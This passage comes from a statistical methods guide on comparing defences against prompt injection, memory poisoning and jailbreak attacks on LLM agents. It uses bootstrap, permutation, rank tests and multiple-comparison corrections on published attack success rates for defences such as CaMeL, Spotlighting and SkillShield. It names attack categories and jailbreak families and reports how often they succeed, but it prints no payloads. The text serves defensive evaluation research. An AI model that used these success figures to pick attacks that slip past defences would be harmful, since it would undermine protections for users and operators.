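Spotlighting's ASR interval overlaps the baseline's almost completely, but the interval for their paired difference, −2.3 to −0.6 points, excludes zero. Progent's estimated reduction is slightly larger, but its interval runs from −4.0 to +0.6, so the data do not show that it reduces ASR. The other six defences all differ from no defence. CaMeL has the lowest ASR, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks.

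Progent's interval is wider because its effect varied more between cases. In the office environment it lowered ASR from 14.8% to 6.4%, but agents there also completed only 43.6% of ordinary tasks. It raised ASR by 1.7 points in software operations and 0.9 in the marketplace. Spotlighting lowered ASR in all three environments, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. An analysis that treated runs as independent would ignore this variation between cases and wrongly show stronger evidence for Progent (p = 0.009) than for Spotlighting (p = 0.02).

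Pairing narrows the margin of error by a factor of six for Spotlighting but hardly at all for CaMeL. Spotlighting leaves most outcomes unchanged, so nearly all of the variation between cases cancels. Almost nothing cancels for CaMeL because it stops almost every attack, so the uncertainty in its effect comes mostly from the baseline.

The table also shows that whether two intervals overlap is a poor test of a difference. Sandwich's interval overlaps the baseline's, but its reduction is about four times its paired margin. Wang notes that a single error bar for each system on a leaderboard generally cannot work for every comparison, because the right margin depends on how each pair's results are correlated.

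Authors sometimes resample correctly but then compare intervals by eye. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences against attacks that corrupt an agent's long-term memory. It used a case bootstrap, but reported a separate interval for each defence and no paired differences. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average attack success rate was 58.8% (55.9 to 61.8) without a defence and 54.3% (51.3 to 57.4) with the Task Shield defence. These intervals overlap, but even an unpaired calculation gives an interval for the reduction of about 0.3 to 8.7 points, which excludes zero. A paired interval would probably be narrower, since both results come from the same cases.

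The task-tampering benchmark has a similar gap, because it publishes each defence's difference from no defence but not the differences between defences. DRIFT-iso's ASR is 3.8 points lower than Sandwich's, and the unpaired margin of error is also about 3.8 points. If the same cases tend to be hard for both defences, the difference would be significant in a paired test, but only the case-level results can confirm this.

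### Differences between attacks

The same draws can test claims about attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that, without a defence, attacks on the agent's decision rules, available actions and view of the current state had higher average success than attacks on its objective. Their intervals clearly support only one of these three differences.

| Target | ASR minus ASR of attacks on the objective, no defence | Same difference with DRIFT-iso |
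|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | +6.2 (+2.0 to +10.4) | +3.1 (+1.0 to +5.4) |
| Available actions | +4.0 (−2.7 to +10.6) | +1.5 (−0.4 to +3.4) |
| Current state | +3.6 (−3.4 to +10.9) | +9.7 (+5.9 to +14.0) |

The broader claim is better supported. With three attacks per case and no defence, attacks on the objective broke 24.8% of cases and attacks drawn from the other targets broke 33.3%, a difference of 8.4 percentage points (2.2 to 15.0). The evidence that DRIFT-iso misses false claims about the current state is also strong.

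Some comparisons cannot be paired. In 52 cases the harm is in a structured value such as an amount, and in 38 it is in free text. ASR without a defence was 3.6 points lower in the first group, but the interval runs from −11.9 to +4.3. Because the two groups contain different cases, case difficulty does not cancel out, and this benchmark cannot detect a 3.6-point difference here even though it can detect Spotlighting's 1.4-point difference.

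### The sign-flip permutation test

A bootstrap interval shows which differences are plausible. A permutation test gives a p-value by asking how often a difference as large as the observed one would appear if the labels of the two defences were interchangeable. Suppose an old and a new defence face ten attacks on each of six invented cases. The old defence's ASR minus the new one's is 40, 30, 20, 20, 10 and −10 points in the six cases. The test works like this:

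1. Average the differences, which gives 18.3 points in favour of the new defence.
2. Flip the signs of any of the six differences and compute the average again. Flipping a sign is the same as swapping the two defences' results on that case.
3. Do this for all 2^6 = 64 patterns of signs.
4. Count the patterns whose average is at least 18.3 points in either direction, and divide by 64.

An average of at least 18.3 points requires a total of at least 110. The total is 130 when every sign is positive, and making either of the two tens negative lowers it to 110. These are the only three sign patterns that total at least 110. Reversing every sign in each gives three more patterns that are equally extreme in the negative direction, so 6 of the 64 patterns count and the p-value is 6/64, or 0.094.

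In general, for G cases with differences d₁ to d_G,

p = (number of sign patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one) / 2^G

The test assumes that cases are independent and that, if the defences are equally good, a case is as likely to favour one by, say, 20 points as it is to favour the other by 20. It does not assume that the differences are normally distributed. The second assumption holds if the defences are interchangeable, but two defences can have the same average ASR without being interchangeable, for example if one is slightly worse in most cases and much better in a few. The differences are then lopsided, and the p-value is only approximate. If each case has a single yes-or-no outcome per defence, every difference is 1, 0 or −1, and the test becomes the exact version of McNemar's test.

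Checking every pattern quickly becomes impractical. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) did so for up to 20 tasks, which means about a million patterns, and drew 100,000 random patterns when it had 36. With random patterns, the usual formula is

p = (1 + number of random patterns at least as extreme) / (1 + number of random patterns)

The added 1 counts the observed pattern and prevents a p-value of zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that with 10,000 random patterns the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001. A reported p of 0.0001 may therefore only mean that none of the random patterns produced a difference as large as the observed one.

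The bootstrap and the sign-flip test can disagree. Resampling the six invented cases gives a 95% interval from 5 to 30 points, which excludes zero, although the sign-flip p-value is 0.094. The two also disagreed in a comparison of AI workflows in *The Organization of Inference* (2026), where the interval ran from −0.158 to −0.008 and the p-value was 0.056. The bootstrap estimates how much the result would vary around the observed difference, while the sign-flip test's distribution is centred on zero. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends claiming an improvement only if the interval lies above zero and the p-value is below 0.05. This rule will miss some real gains, but it suits small benchmarks, where the bootstrap is least reliable.

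### The smallest possible p-value

A sign-flip test cannot produce an arbitrarily small p-value. The observed pattern always counts as extreme, and so does its mirror image, which gives the same difference in the opposite direction. With G clusters, at least two of the 2^G patterns therefore count, and

smallest two-sided p = 2/2^G

| Clusters | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
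| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 0.004 |
| 11 | 0.001 |

With five clusters, no result can be significant at the 0.05 level, however large the effect. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) makes the general point that a permutation test never rejects the null hypothesis if the significance threshold is too low for the number of possible rearrangements. Once the threshold is attainable, power can approach 100% for a large enough effect, even with few clusters.

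This matters for Zhang and colleagues' data if the claim is about language models in general, because each of the five models is then a cluster. The table shows each model's change in ASR, in points, and the p-value from flipping the signs of the five changes.

| Defence | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | −1.1 | +0.1 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1.1 | 0.125 |
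| Sandwich | −6.6 | −7.1 | −10.0 | −6.4 | −3.1 | 0.0625 |
| DRIFT-iso | −15.4 | −9.9 | −13.1 | −5.9 | −7.9 | 0.0625 |

Although Sandwich and DRIFT-iso helped every model, their p-values in the resampling test cannot fall below 0.0625. A t-test on Sandwich's five changes gives a p-value of about 0.004, but it assumes that the effects on different models follow a normal distribution, and five values are too few to confirm this.

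The number of clusters in the formula excludes cases where the defences tie, because flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing. Corrections for multiple tests raise the minimum p-value further. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, so a team that uses it to test seven defences against a baseline needs at least nine cases with a nonzero difference before any result can be significant at the 0.05 level.

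*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) shows how severe this can be. It measured whether language models write safer working code when they see security tests first or get feedback from failed ones. Its 2,705 runs covered only 31 tasks, in benchmarks of 9, 11 and 11. With sign-flip tests over tasks and Holm's correction, the smallest p-value was 0.125.

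The number of tasks alone does not explain this, since nine tasks can give an uncorrected p-value as low as 0.004. A p-value of exactly 0.125 would result from four tasks with nonzero differences, all in the same direction, from five such tasks after correction for two comparisons, or from six after correction for four. Liang and colleagues do not report which of these, if any, produced the figure. Ties were common, with two kinds of feedback giving the same outcome in 453 of 465 paired runs.

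The largest gain in the study was on a nine-task benchmark, where showing the tests first raised one model's success rate from 22.2% to 73.3%. Treating the 45 runs per method as independent would give a p-value of about 0.000001. Significance tests over tasks rather than runs found no significant difference anywhere in the study after correction. This result is weak evidence against the method because so few tasks could have revealed a benefit, so Liang and colleagues emphasise the size of the effects.

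### Few cases and single runs

The case bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few cases, as Arawjo also found in simulations, partly because estimates from a small sample understate the uncertainty. An interval based on the t distribution allows for this. For the six invented cases, it runs from 0.3 to 36.4 points, about 45% wider than the bootstrap interval. With 90 cases, the corresponding correction is only about 2%. Many agent benchmarks are between these sizes. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives 10 to 100 tasks as the typical size of real datasets.

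Ninety cases can still be too few if attacks rarely succeed. Against CaMeL, attacks on a single part of the agent's decision succeeded on at least one of the five models in only 16 cases. The interval for CaMeL's ASR, 0.5% to 2.1%, therefore depends heavily on a few cases.

A defence that stopped every attack would get a bootstrap interval from 0% to 0%, because every draw would contain only zeros. A Clopper–Pearson interval is safer here if it counts cases rather than runs. With 90 unbroken cases, the upper limit on the share of similar cases that the same set of attacks would break is 4.0%. Counting the 7,165 runs as independent would give a misleading limit of 0.05%.

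Zhang and colleagues ran each attack only once per model and defence, so their intervals include generation noise but cannot show how much of the spread it causes, or how often a rerun of the same attack would end differently. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) warns that, for agents it ran only once, intervals from resampling tasks should not be read as uncertainty across repeated runs. This warning is too cautious for noise that is independent between runs, but it is right about anything that shifts a whole evaluation at once, such as a provider changing a model during the week of the test. Such a change affects all cases together and does not show up in the differences between them, so only repeating the whole evaluation at another time can reveal it.

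### Which level to resample

Resampling shows how a result could vary with whatever is redrawn while everything else stays fixed, so the right level of resampling depends on the claim.

| Claim | What to resample | Available in Zhang and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| The defence would lower these five models' average ASR on new cases of the same kind. | Whole cases, with all their runs | 90 cases |
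| A rerun on the same cases would give a similar result. | Repeated runs within each case | One run per attack, so no test is possible |
| The defence helps other models on these cases. | Models | Five models, two of them from the same company |
| The defence helps other models on new cases. | Models and cases | Limited by the five models |
| The defence works in other kinds of environment. | Environments | Three, so a sign-flip test cannot go below 0.25 |

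Zhang and colleagues' intervals support only the first claim. Redrawing cases 10,000 times adds no information about a sixth model.

One study may need to resample at several levels. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, resamples its 14 test tasks to get intervals for the scores on its leaderboard. When it measures how two scores are correlated across models, it resamples the models instead.

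For a claim about both new models and new cases, the right procedure depends on whether the models share cases. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a two-stage bootstrap, which redraws the 53 top-level groups and then redraws cases separately within each drawn group. That suits data where each group has its own cases. On the task-tampering benchmark every model faced the same cases, so a better procedure would draw one set of models and one set of cases, then use every combination of the two. A case that is hard for every model then stays hard for every model in the draw. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) develops permutation tests for data grouped in two ways, as these are by model and by case, although the tests can be too strict when few rearrangements are possible.

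Cases can be related to each other. Pan and colleagues built 1,016 cases from 235 scenarios, using the same scenario for several types of attack. Their interval for the average over all five attack types is about as wide as it would be if the results for each type were independent. If scenarios that are easy to exploit with one type of attack are also easy to exploit with another, that interval is too narrow. Resampling whole scenarios would correct it.

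Researchers also have to decide whether their claim assumes a fixed mix of environments. AgentHPOBench resamples tasks separately within each research category, so the number from each category is the same in every draw. Zhang and colleagues draw from all 90 cases together, so the shares of office, software and marketplace cases vary between draws. Fixing those shares would narrow the baseline interval by only about 3%, because most of the variation is between cases in the same environment.

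## Ranking many defences over many settings

Defence papers often report results in several settings, and averaging them can hide how a defence did in each one. If undefended ASR is 60% on one benchmark and 4% on another, the first largely decides the average. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) sets out a standard alternative in machine learning, which is to compare methods by their ranks within each setting. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (Wainer, 2016) uses this procedure. Defence papers rarely have more than a handful of settings, so the procedure is much less able to detect differences between defences.

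### Two defences: the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

For two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works like a sign-flip test on ranks:

1. Compute the difference between the two defences in each setting and drop any zeros.
2. Rank the n remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs. Tied differences share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences, then those of the negative ones. The smaller sum is W.
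4. Count the sign patterns, out of 2^n, in which the smaller sum is W or less. Their share is the p-value.

With many settings, researchers can skip the counting and compare this value with a bell curve:

z = (W − n(n + 1)/4) / √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24)

Zhang and colleagues report ASR separately for the six parts of the agent's decision and for compound attacks, which gives seven differences in ASR between no defence and Progent.

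| Attack target | ASR without defence minus ASR with Progent, in points | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| Decision rule | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| Consequences | 1.7 | 3 |
| Available actions | 2.0 | 4 |
| Meaning of an observed value | −0.8 | 2 |
| Current state | 0.5 | 1 |
| Compound | 3.4 | 7 |

The only negative difference has rank 2, so W = 2. The negative ranks sum to 2 or less in three of the 128 sign patterns, and the positive ranks do in three others. The p-value is 6/128, or 0.047, so Progent appears to reduce ASR.

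This conclusion is unreliable because the test assumes that the seven differences are independent, but they come from largely the same 90 cases. If Progent suits those cases, it will look good against most types of attack. The case bootstrap allows for the overlap, and its interval for Progent included zero.

### Many defences: Friedman and Nemenyi

To compare more than two methods, Demšar's procedure first uses the Friedman test to check whether the methods differ at all, then the Nemenyi test to look for the pairs that differ. Both tests rank the methods within blocks, where a block is a setting or group of settings in which every method has a result.

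Zhang and colleagues' three environments can serve as blocks, because each has its own cases. The table shows ASR averaged over the five models, with the rank in brackets. Sandwich and Progent tie in the office environment and share ranks 5 and 6.

| | Office | Software | Marketplace | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0.6% (1) | 2.2% (1) | 0.9% (1) | 1.00 |
| DRIFT-iso | 4.2% (2) | 8.9% (2) | 6.4% (3) | 2.33 |
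| DRIFT-full | 4.6% (4) | 10.5% (3) | 5.6% (2) | 3.00 |
| ARGUS | 4.4% (3) | 13.6% (4) | 10.7% (5) | 4.00 |
| Sandwich | 6.4% (5.5) | 16.4% (5) | 7.9% (4) | 4.83 |
| Spotlighting | 12.8% (7) | 21.8% (6) | 11.9% (6) | 6.33 |
| Progent | 6.4% (5.5) | 25.1% (8) | 13.6% (8) | 7.17 |
| No defence | 14.8% (8) | 23.4% (7) | 12.7% (7) | 7.33 |

With N blocks, k conditions and mean ranks R₁ to R_k, the Friedman statistic is

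χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [sum of R² − k(k + 1)²/4]

The last term is what the sum of squares would be if every condition had the same mean rank, which is 4.5 here. The statistic therefore grows as the mean ranks spread out. For these data it is

χ² = 0.5 × (200.06 − 162) = 19.0

If the eight conditions were equally good, the statistic would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with k − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom. That gives a p-value of 0.008.

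Demšar prefers a version by Iman and Davenport, because the chi-square approximation is too conservative:

F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²) = 19.3

Comparing this statistic to the F distribution with k − 1 = 7 and (k − 1)(N − 1) = 14 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.000004. Both versions of the test reject the hypothesis that all eight conditions are equally good.

The Nemenyi test then sets one threshold for every pair, the critical difference. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, give it as

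CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

where q depends on the number of conditions and the significance level. For eight conditions at the 0.05 level it is 3.031, so

CD = 3.031 × √(72/18) = 6.06

CaMeL's mean rank is 6.33 below that of no defence and 6.17 below Progent's. No other pair reaches the difference of 6.06 that the test requires. CaMeL is therefore the only defence that the test distinguishes from no defence, but it also reduces utility the most.

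Papers usually show such results in a critical difference diagram. It places the mean ranks along a line and uses bars to join methods that do not differ significantly.

### Why the rank test finds less than the bootstrap

In the case bootstrap, six of the seven defences lower ASR, but only one does in the Nemenyi test. The bootstrap keeps the three environments fixed and estimates how the averages would change with new cases. The Nemenyi test instead treats the environments as a sample and tests whether the same order would appear in other environments. Three environments are little evidence of that, especially as one team designed all of them.

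The critical difference depends on the number of blocks and conditions, not on the number of cases in each block. A thousand times as many cases would make the ranks more reliable, but the threshold would still be 6.06. The average ranks of eight conditions can differ by at most 7, so two defences differ significantly only if one ranks near the top and the other near the bottom in almost every block.

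For a given gap in mean rank, the number of blocks needed is

N ≥ k(k + 1)/6 × (q/gap)²

If the mean ranks stayed the same, DRIFT-iso would need 5 environments to differ significantly from no defence, Sandwich would need 18, and Spotlighting would need 111. Wainer compared 14 algorithms on 115 datasets, which by the same formula gives a critical difference in mean rank of about 1.85 out of a possible 13. That test could detect much smaller differences, but the three best algorithms still did not differ significantly.

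Part of the weakness comes from the approximations, which assume many blocks. If three environments ranked all eight conditions in the same order, the Friedman statistic would reach its maximum of 21, and the chi-square approximation would give a p-value of 0.004. The exact p-value would be far smaller. Eight equally good conditions can fall into 40,320 orders, so the chance that the second and third environments both match the first is 1 in 40,320², or about 1 in 1.6 billion.

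The Nemenyi threshold has the same problem. Counting the possible ranks shows that if all eight conditions were equally good, the chance of any gap above 6.06 would be less than 1%, rather than the intended 5%. A threshold of 6.0 would still keep the false-positive rate below 3%.

Sandwich and Progent tie in the office environment only because the published rates are given to one decimal place. If Progent's exact rate were slightly lower than Sandwich's, the gap between Progent and CaMeL would shrink to 6.0, which misses the standard threshold but is still significant under the exact count. Even under the exact count, no other defence comes close to differing significantly from no defence.

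### Verdicts that depend on the other entries

A comparison of two defences should depend on the results of those two defences. The Nemenyi test does not have this property, because adding or removing a third defence changes both the ranks and the critical difference. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, credit this objection to Benavoli and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' data show how serious it is:

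| Conditions in the analysis | Defence compared with no defence | Gap in mean rank | Critical difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | CaMeL | 6.33 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Without DRIFT-iso and DRIFT-full | CaMeL | 4.33 | 4.35 | No |
| CaMeL and no defence only | CaMeL | 1.00 | 1.13 | No |
| All eight | DRIFT-iso | 5.00 | 6.06 | No |
| Only those with at least 90% benign utility | DRIFT-iso | 3.00 | 2.71 | Yes |

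CaMeL's results are the same in the first three rows, but it beats the no-defence baseline only when the table includes the two DRIFT defences. DRIFT-iso, by contrast, becomes significantly better than the baseline once the analysis leaves out the defences that complete too few ordinary tasks.

Authors can benefit from this, even by accident. A paper that introduces a defence often includes several weaker versions of it to show what each part contributes. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues simulated this with two algorithms for classifying time series, DrCIF and TS-CHIEF, on 108 datasets. When they replaced a weakened copy of TS-CHIEF with a weakened copy of DrCIF, DrCIF moved ahead of TS-CHIEF. The difference between the originals also became statistically significant, although neither algorithm's results had changed.

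Researchers can limit the problem by choosing the defences before they see the results and leaving out ablations of their own method. This prevents deliberate manipulation, but two careful teams with different baselines could still reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of defences.

### The size of each win

Ranks also discard the size of each win. In an invented example from Rajabinasab and colleagues, method A scores 95% and method B scores 50% on 20 datasets. On another 20 datasets, B scores 95% and A scores 94%. Each method wins 20 times, so their average ranks are equal, though almost anyone would choose A.

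The usual argument for ranking defences and ignoring the size of the gaps between them is that a gap of 5 points may mean something different on each dataset. This is a good argument when settings have different outcome measures. It is weaker when every setting reports an ASR with the same definition of success, because a fall of 10 points then means ten fewer successful attacks per hundred in every setting.

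Rajabinasab and colleagues propose a compromise, magnitude-aware rank statistics (MARS), which multiplies each rank by a weight. In terms of ASR, the weight in each setting is

w = (highest ASR − lowest ASR) / (highest ASR − this defence's ASR)

The best defence has a weight of 1, and the weight rises as a defence approaches the worst. The formula would divide by zero for the worst one, so it receives the next-highest weight plus the largest gap between neighbouring weights. Applying this to the three environments gives the following mean scores, where lower is better:

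| | Mean ASR | Mean rank | MARS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| DRIFT-iso | 6.6% | 2.33 | 3.6 |
| DRIFT-full | 7.0% | 3.00 | 4.5 |
| Sandwich | 10.4% | 4.83 | 10.5 |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 4.00 | 11.3 |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 6.33 | 45.4 |
| No defence | 17.0% | 7.33 | 97.7 |
| Progent | 15.4% | 7.17 | 111.8 |

These scores poorly reflect the sizes of the differences in ASR. CaMeL's ASR is 5.3 points lower than DRIFT-iso's, which adds 2.6 to the score, while Spotlighting's is 1.4 points lower than with no defence, which adds 52. The weight grows very quickly near the worst result, so small differences among weak defences dominate the scores. MARS also scales its critical difference with the spread of the scores. For these data the critical difference exceeds 110, so MARS no longer distinguishes even CaMeL from no defence.

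Rajabinasab and colleagues support MARS with only six synthetic scenarios, most of which they designed to show where ordinary ranks fail. They advise researchers to keep using Wilcoxon tests to decide significance. For ASRs on a common scale, the average difference in points with a confidence interval shows magnitude more directly than MARS does.

### Blocks that share cases

The three environments were one choice of blocks, and the same runs can also be grouped by model or by type of attack. Each grouping gives a different result from the Nemenyi test:

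| Blocks | Number | Critical difference | Defences that separate from no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 3 | 6.06 | CaMeL |
| Models | 5 | 4.70 | CaMeL, DRIFT-iso |
| Attack types | 7 | 3.97 | CaMeL, DRIFT-iso, DRIFT-full |
| Every combination of model and attack type | 35 | 1.77 | CaMeL, DRIFT-iso, DRIFT-full, ARGUS, Sandwich |

The last row involved no additional attacks, so it provides weaker evidence than 35 separate experiments would. The Friedman and Nemenyi tests assume that the ranks in one block are independent of those in another. Here every model faced the same 90 cases, and most cases appear under most attack types, so the test counts the same cases many times.

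Researchers can still reasonably use models as blocks if their claim is about other models on these same cases. If the claim is about new environments, they should average over models and attacks within each environment before ranking the defences. They should also choose the blocks before seeing the results, because five defences can appear effective when all 35 combinations are used as blocks, compared with one in a cautious analysis.

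Separate benchmarks avoid some of this overlap, but they are not a random sample either. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues argue that researchers often select and tune methods because they do well on particular benchmarks, so it is hard to say what wider population the results represent. They recommend reading p-values as descriptions of how consistently two methods differ on the benchmark, not as predictions for new tasks. This reading is sensible for most defence tables, because researchers picked the attacks and models by hand.

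### Pairwise tests and the comparison matrix

One way to stop other defences from affecting a comparison is to run a separate Wilcoxon test on each pair. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues report that this approach has increasingly replaced the Nemenyi test. The Wilcoxon test also takes some account of the size of differences, because it gives larger ones higher ranks.

However, pairwise tests need more blocks. With three environments, a Wilcoxon test cannot give a p-value below 0.25, so it could not find a significant difference in Zhang and colleagues' data. The Nemenyi test could distinguish CaMeL from no defence because it also used the ranks of the six other defences. A team testing all 28 pairs at a corrected threshold of 0.05/28 would need at least 11 blocks to find a significant difference, even if one member of a pair did better in every block.

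Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose showing the results as a multiple comparison matrix. Each cell compares the method in its row with the method in its column, and contains:

- the average difference between them
- the numbers of wins, ties and losses
- the p-value from a Wilcoxon test, with no correction for other comparisons

The matrix orders the methods by average performance, so adding a method creates a new row and column without changing any existing cell or the order of the other methods. In the paper's example, the classifier MultiROCKET is on average 1.27 points more accurate than H-InceptionTime. It wins on 60 datasets, ties on 12 and loses on 36, with a p-value of 0.015.

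This format would suit defence papers well because readers could see whether a defence wins by a little in every setting or by a lot in one. They could also compare the same pair of defences across papers that used the same settings. They would need to interpret the uncorrected p-values carefully, though, because a large matrix will contain some low ones by chance.

### Corrections for many comparisons

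The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests. If seven defences are no better than the baseline and the tests are independent, comparing each defence with the baseline at a 0.05 threshold gives a 30% chance of at least one false positive. With 28 tests, the chance is 76%. Zhang and colleagues' 40 configurations of model and defence form 780 pairs, and testing every pair at this threshold would give 39 false positives on average if all the configurations were equally good.

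Wainer criticises an earlier study of 179 classification programs for comparing the top program with the next nine using t-tests, apparently without any correction for multiple comparisons. He suspects that very few, if any, of the study's pairwise differences would have been significant under a Nemenyi test.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. Holm's correction gives the same protection and never finds less:

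1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all the later ones are not significant.

Holm's thresholds rise because, once a difference is established, only the remaining comparisons can produce a false positive. For example, in a comparison of five methods, which form ten pairs, the p-value for MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime was 0.0149, the seventh smallest. The seventh threshold is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the difference was not significant after correction.

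After the correction, six of the seven defences on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark still lower ASR on new cases of the same kind. Their intervals imply p-values of about 0.17 for Progent, the exception, about 0.001 for Spotlighting, and far below 0.001 for the other five. Spotlighting's p-value is the highest of the six, and it is below both its Holm threshold of 0.025 and the Bonferroni threshold of 0.007.

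Shaffer's correction improves on Holm's by using the logical relations between pairwise comparisons. Eight conditions form 28 pairs. If CaMeL truly differs from the no-defence condition, each of the six other defences can equal at most one of the two. At most 21 of the remaining 27 pairs can then be equal, so the second threshold is 0.05/21 instead of Holm's 0.05/27.

The Romano–Wolf correction takes account of how the comparisons are related. Seven comparisons with the same baseline on the same cases tend to err together, so the chance of at least one false positive is lower than for seven independent tests. The method measures this by resampling:

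1. Divide each observed difference by its standard error.
2. Redraw whole cases many times. In each draw, measure how far every difference moves from its observed value, again in standard errors, and keep the largest movement.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these largest movements as the threshold. Any observed difference above it is significant.
4. Remove the significant comparisons and repeat with the rest, until no more pass.

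Arawjo found that Romano–Wolf performed well in simulations but was unstable with few cases, and recommends it only for 30 or more cases. For smaller samples, evalstats defaults to Shaffer's correction. Zhang and colleagues could use Romano–Wolf because they had 90 cases and shared draws for every defence.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues object to all such corrections because the corrections again make the result for two methods depend on which others are compared. They took four time-series classifiers and added each of the 3,876 sets of four others from a pool of 19. With Holm's correction, the original four showed four different patterns of significant differences, depending on which others were present. An author who wants to show that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best one could add more methods to the comparison.

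Their objection is sound for a reader who cares about one particular pair. It is less convincing for an author who tests many pairs and highlights the significant ones, because the chance of a false claim grows with the number of tests. Authors can address both cases by naming their main comparisons in advance, correcting for those, and publishing all the uncorrected p-values.

### Why the top defence looks better than it is

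The defence at the top of a table has usually benefited from some luck, even when no significance test is involved. Suppose that 29 defences all have a true ASR of 20%, and researchers test each on a separate set of 100 cases. Each measured ASR has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the lowest of the 29 tends to be about two standard deviations below the true rate. The apparent winner therefore has an expected measured ASR of about 12%.

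An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for this. If the winner's observed ASR is 12%, its 95% Wilson interval is 7.0% to 19.8%, which excludes the true rate. The winner's observed ASR is 12% or lower about half the time, so its interval misses the true rate about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

The bias is smaller when all the defences face the same cases, because they share some of the luck. If the outcomes of any two defences had a correlation of 0.5, the expected lowest ASR would be about 14%. The bias also shrinks with more cases and matters less when the winner is far ahead, as with CaMeL's lead over DRIFT-iso, which is too large for luck to explain.

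The table leaves out variants that researchers tried and discarded during development. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that a correction should in principle count these too, but readers cannot know how many there were. If a team tried 29 prompts on the test cases and published the best, the result has the same bias as the winning result in a table of 29 defences.

The most reliable solution is to choose the defence on one set of cases and measure its ASR on another. In the example, the winner's expected ASR on the new cases is 20%.

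### Tests across attack categories

*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilcoxon tests on an unusually large set of comparisons. SkillShield protects coding agents by adding up to 10,000 characters of security rules to the system prompt. One version derives the rules from known attacks, and the other from cases where an undefended agent complied. The paper compares both versions with five other defences on six models, which makes 60 comparisons for each type of attack.

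Execution attacks ask the agent to run harmful commands. Each comparison used the RedCode benchmark's 27 categories of these attacks as blocks. A Bonferroni correction for the five rival defences set the significance threshold at 0.05/5 = 0.01, and 54 of the 60 comparisons met it. The other six all involved Nemotron-Nano-9B, where one rival defence already worked well.

The correction covers only five tests at a time, so it does not control the family-wise error rate across all 60. This hardly affects the overall conclusion, because 54 of the 60 tests were significant at the 0.01 level. If SkillShield were no better than its rivals, fewer than one would be significant on average.

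More importantly, the tests cover only the most favourable set-up, in which the operator knows the exact category of attack in advance and loads rules written for it. In this set-up, the two versions have average ASRs of 14.5% and 10.1%. The default set-up uses one set of rules for all categories. With rules from known attacks, its ASR is 43.6%, slightly above the 42.7% of Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters requests. The 54 significant results do not cover this comparison.

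For requests to write malware, 31 of 60 comparisons passed. RedCode has only eight malware families, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁸ = 0.0078. The next smallest is 0.0156, which is above the 0.01 threshold. SkillShield therefore had to do better in all eight families to pass a comparison.

This requirement penalised the strongest results. When SkillShield and another defence both reduced the severity score to zero for a family, the test dropped that family as a tie. With seven families, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0156, even if SkillShield wins in all of them. In 11 comparisons, SkillShield did better in every family that was not tied but still missed the threshold.

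Holm's correction might have made some of these results significant while keeping the same 5% limit on the chance of any false positive. Its third threshold for five tests is 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so if SkillShield had beaten two of the five rivals with p = 0.0078, a third result with p = 0.0156 would also have passed.

*Safety Context Injection* used even fewer blocks: five families of jailbreak. It tested a defence that analyses each request and adds a safety report to the prompt. It ran a paired t-test over the five families for each combination of two benchmarks, two reasoning models, two outcome measures and three versions of the defence. Only one of these 24 tests gave a p-value below 0.05, and about one would be expected by chance if the defence had no effect. That p-value was 0.031, well above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.002 for 24 tests.

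The paper acknowledges that five families give little statistical power, and treats Cohen's d_z, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, as its main evidence. But with five families in every test, d_z is the t-statistic divided by √5, so it carries the same information as the p-value. All 24 t-statistics favour the defence, but they are weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be, because many of the tests share the same undefended results.

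The tests measured the gap in safety between the model's reasoning and its final answer, which is not what the main claim is about. The two can differ because a model can reason cautiously and still answer harmfully. A defence that makes both safer can greatly reduce ASR without changing the gap.

The published ASRs allow a more relevant test. On the AdvBench benchmark, the version that uses DeepSeek V3.2 as its analyst lowered the ASR of Qwen3-Thinking's final answers in all five families:

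| Jailbreak family | ASR without defence | ASR with defence |
|---|---|---|
| DarkCite | 82% | 7% |
| DRA | 98% | 1% |
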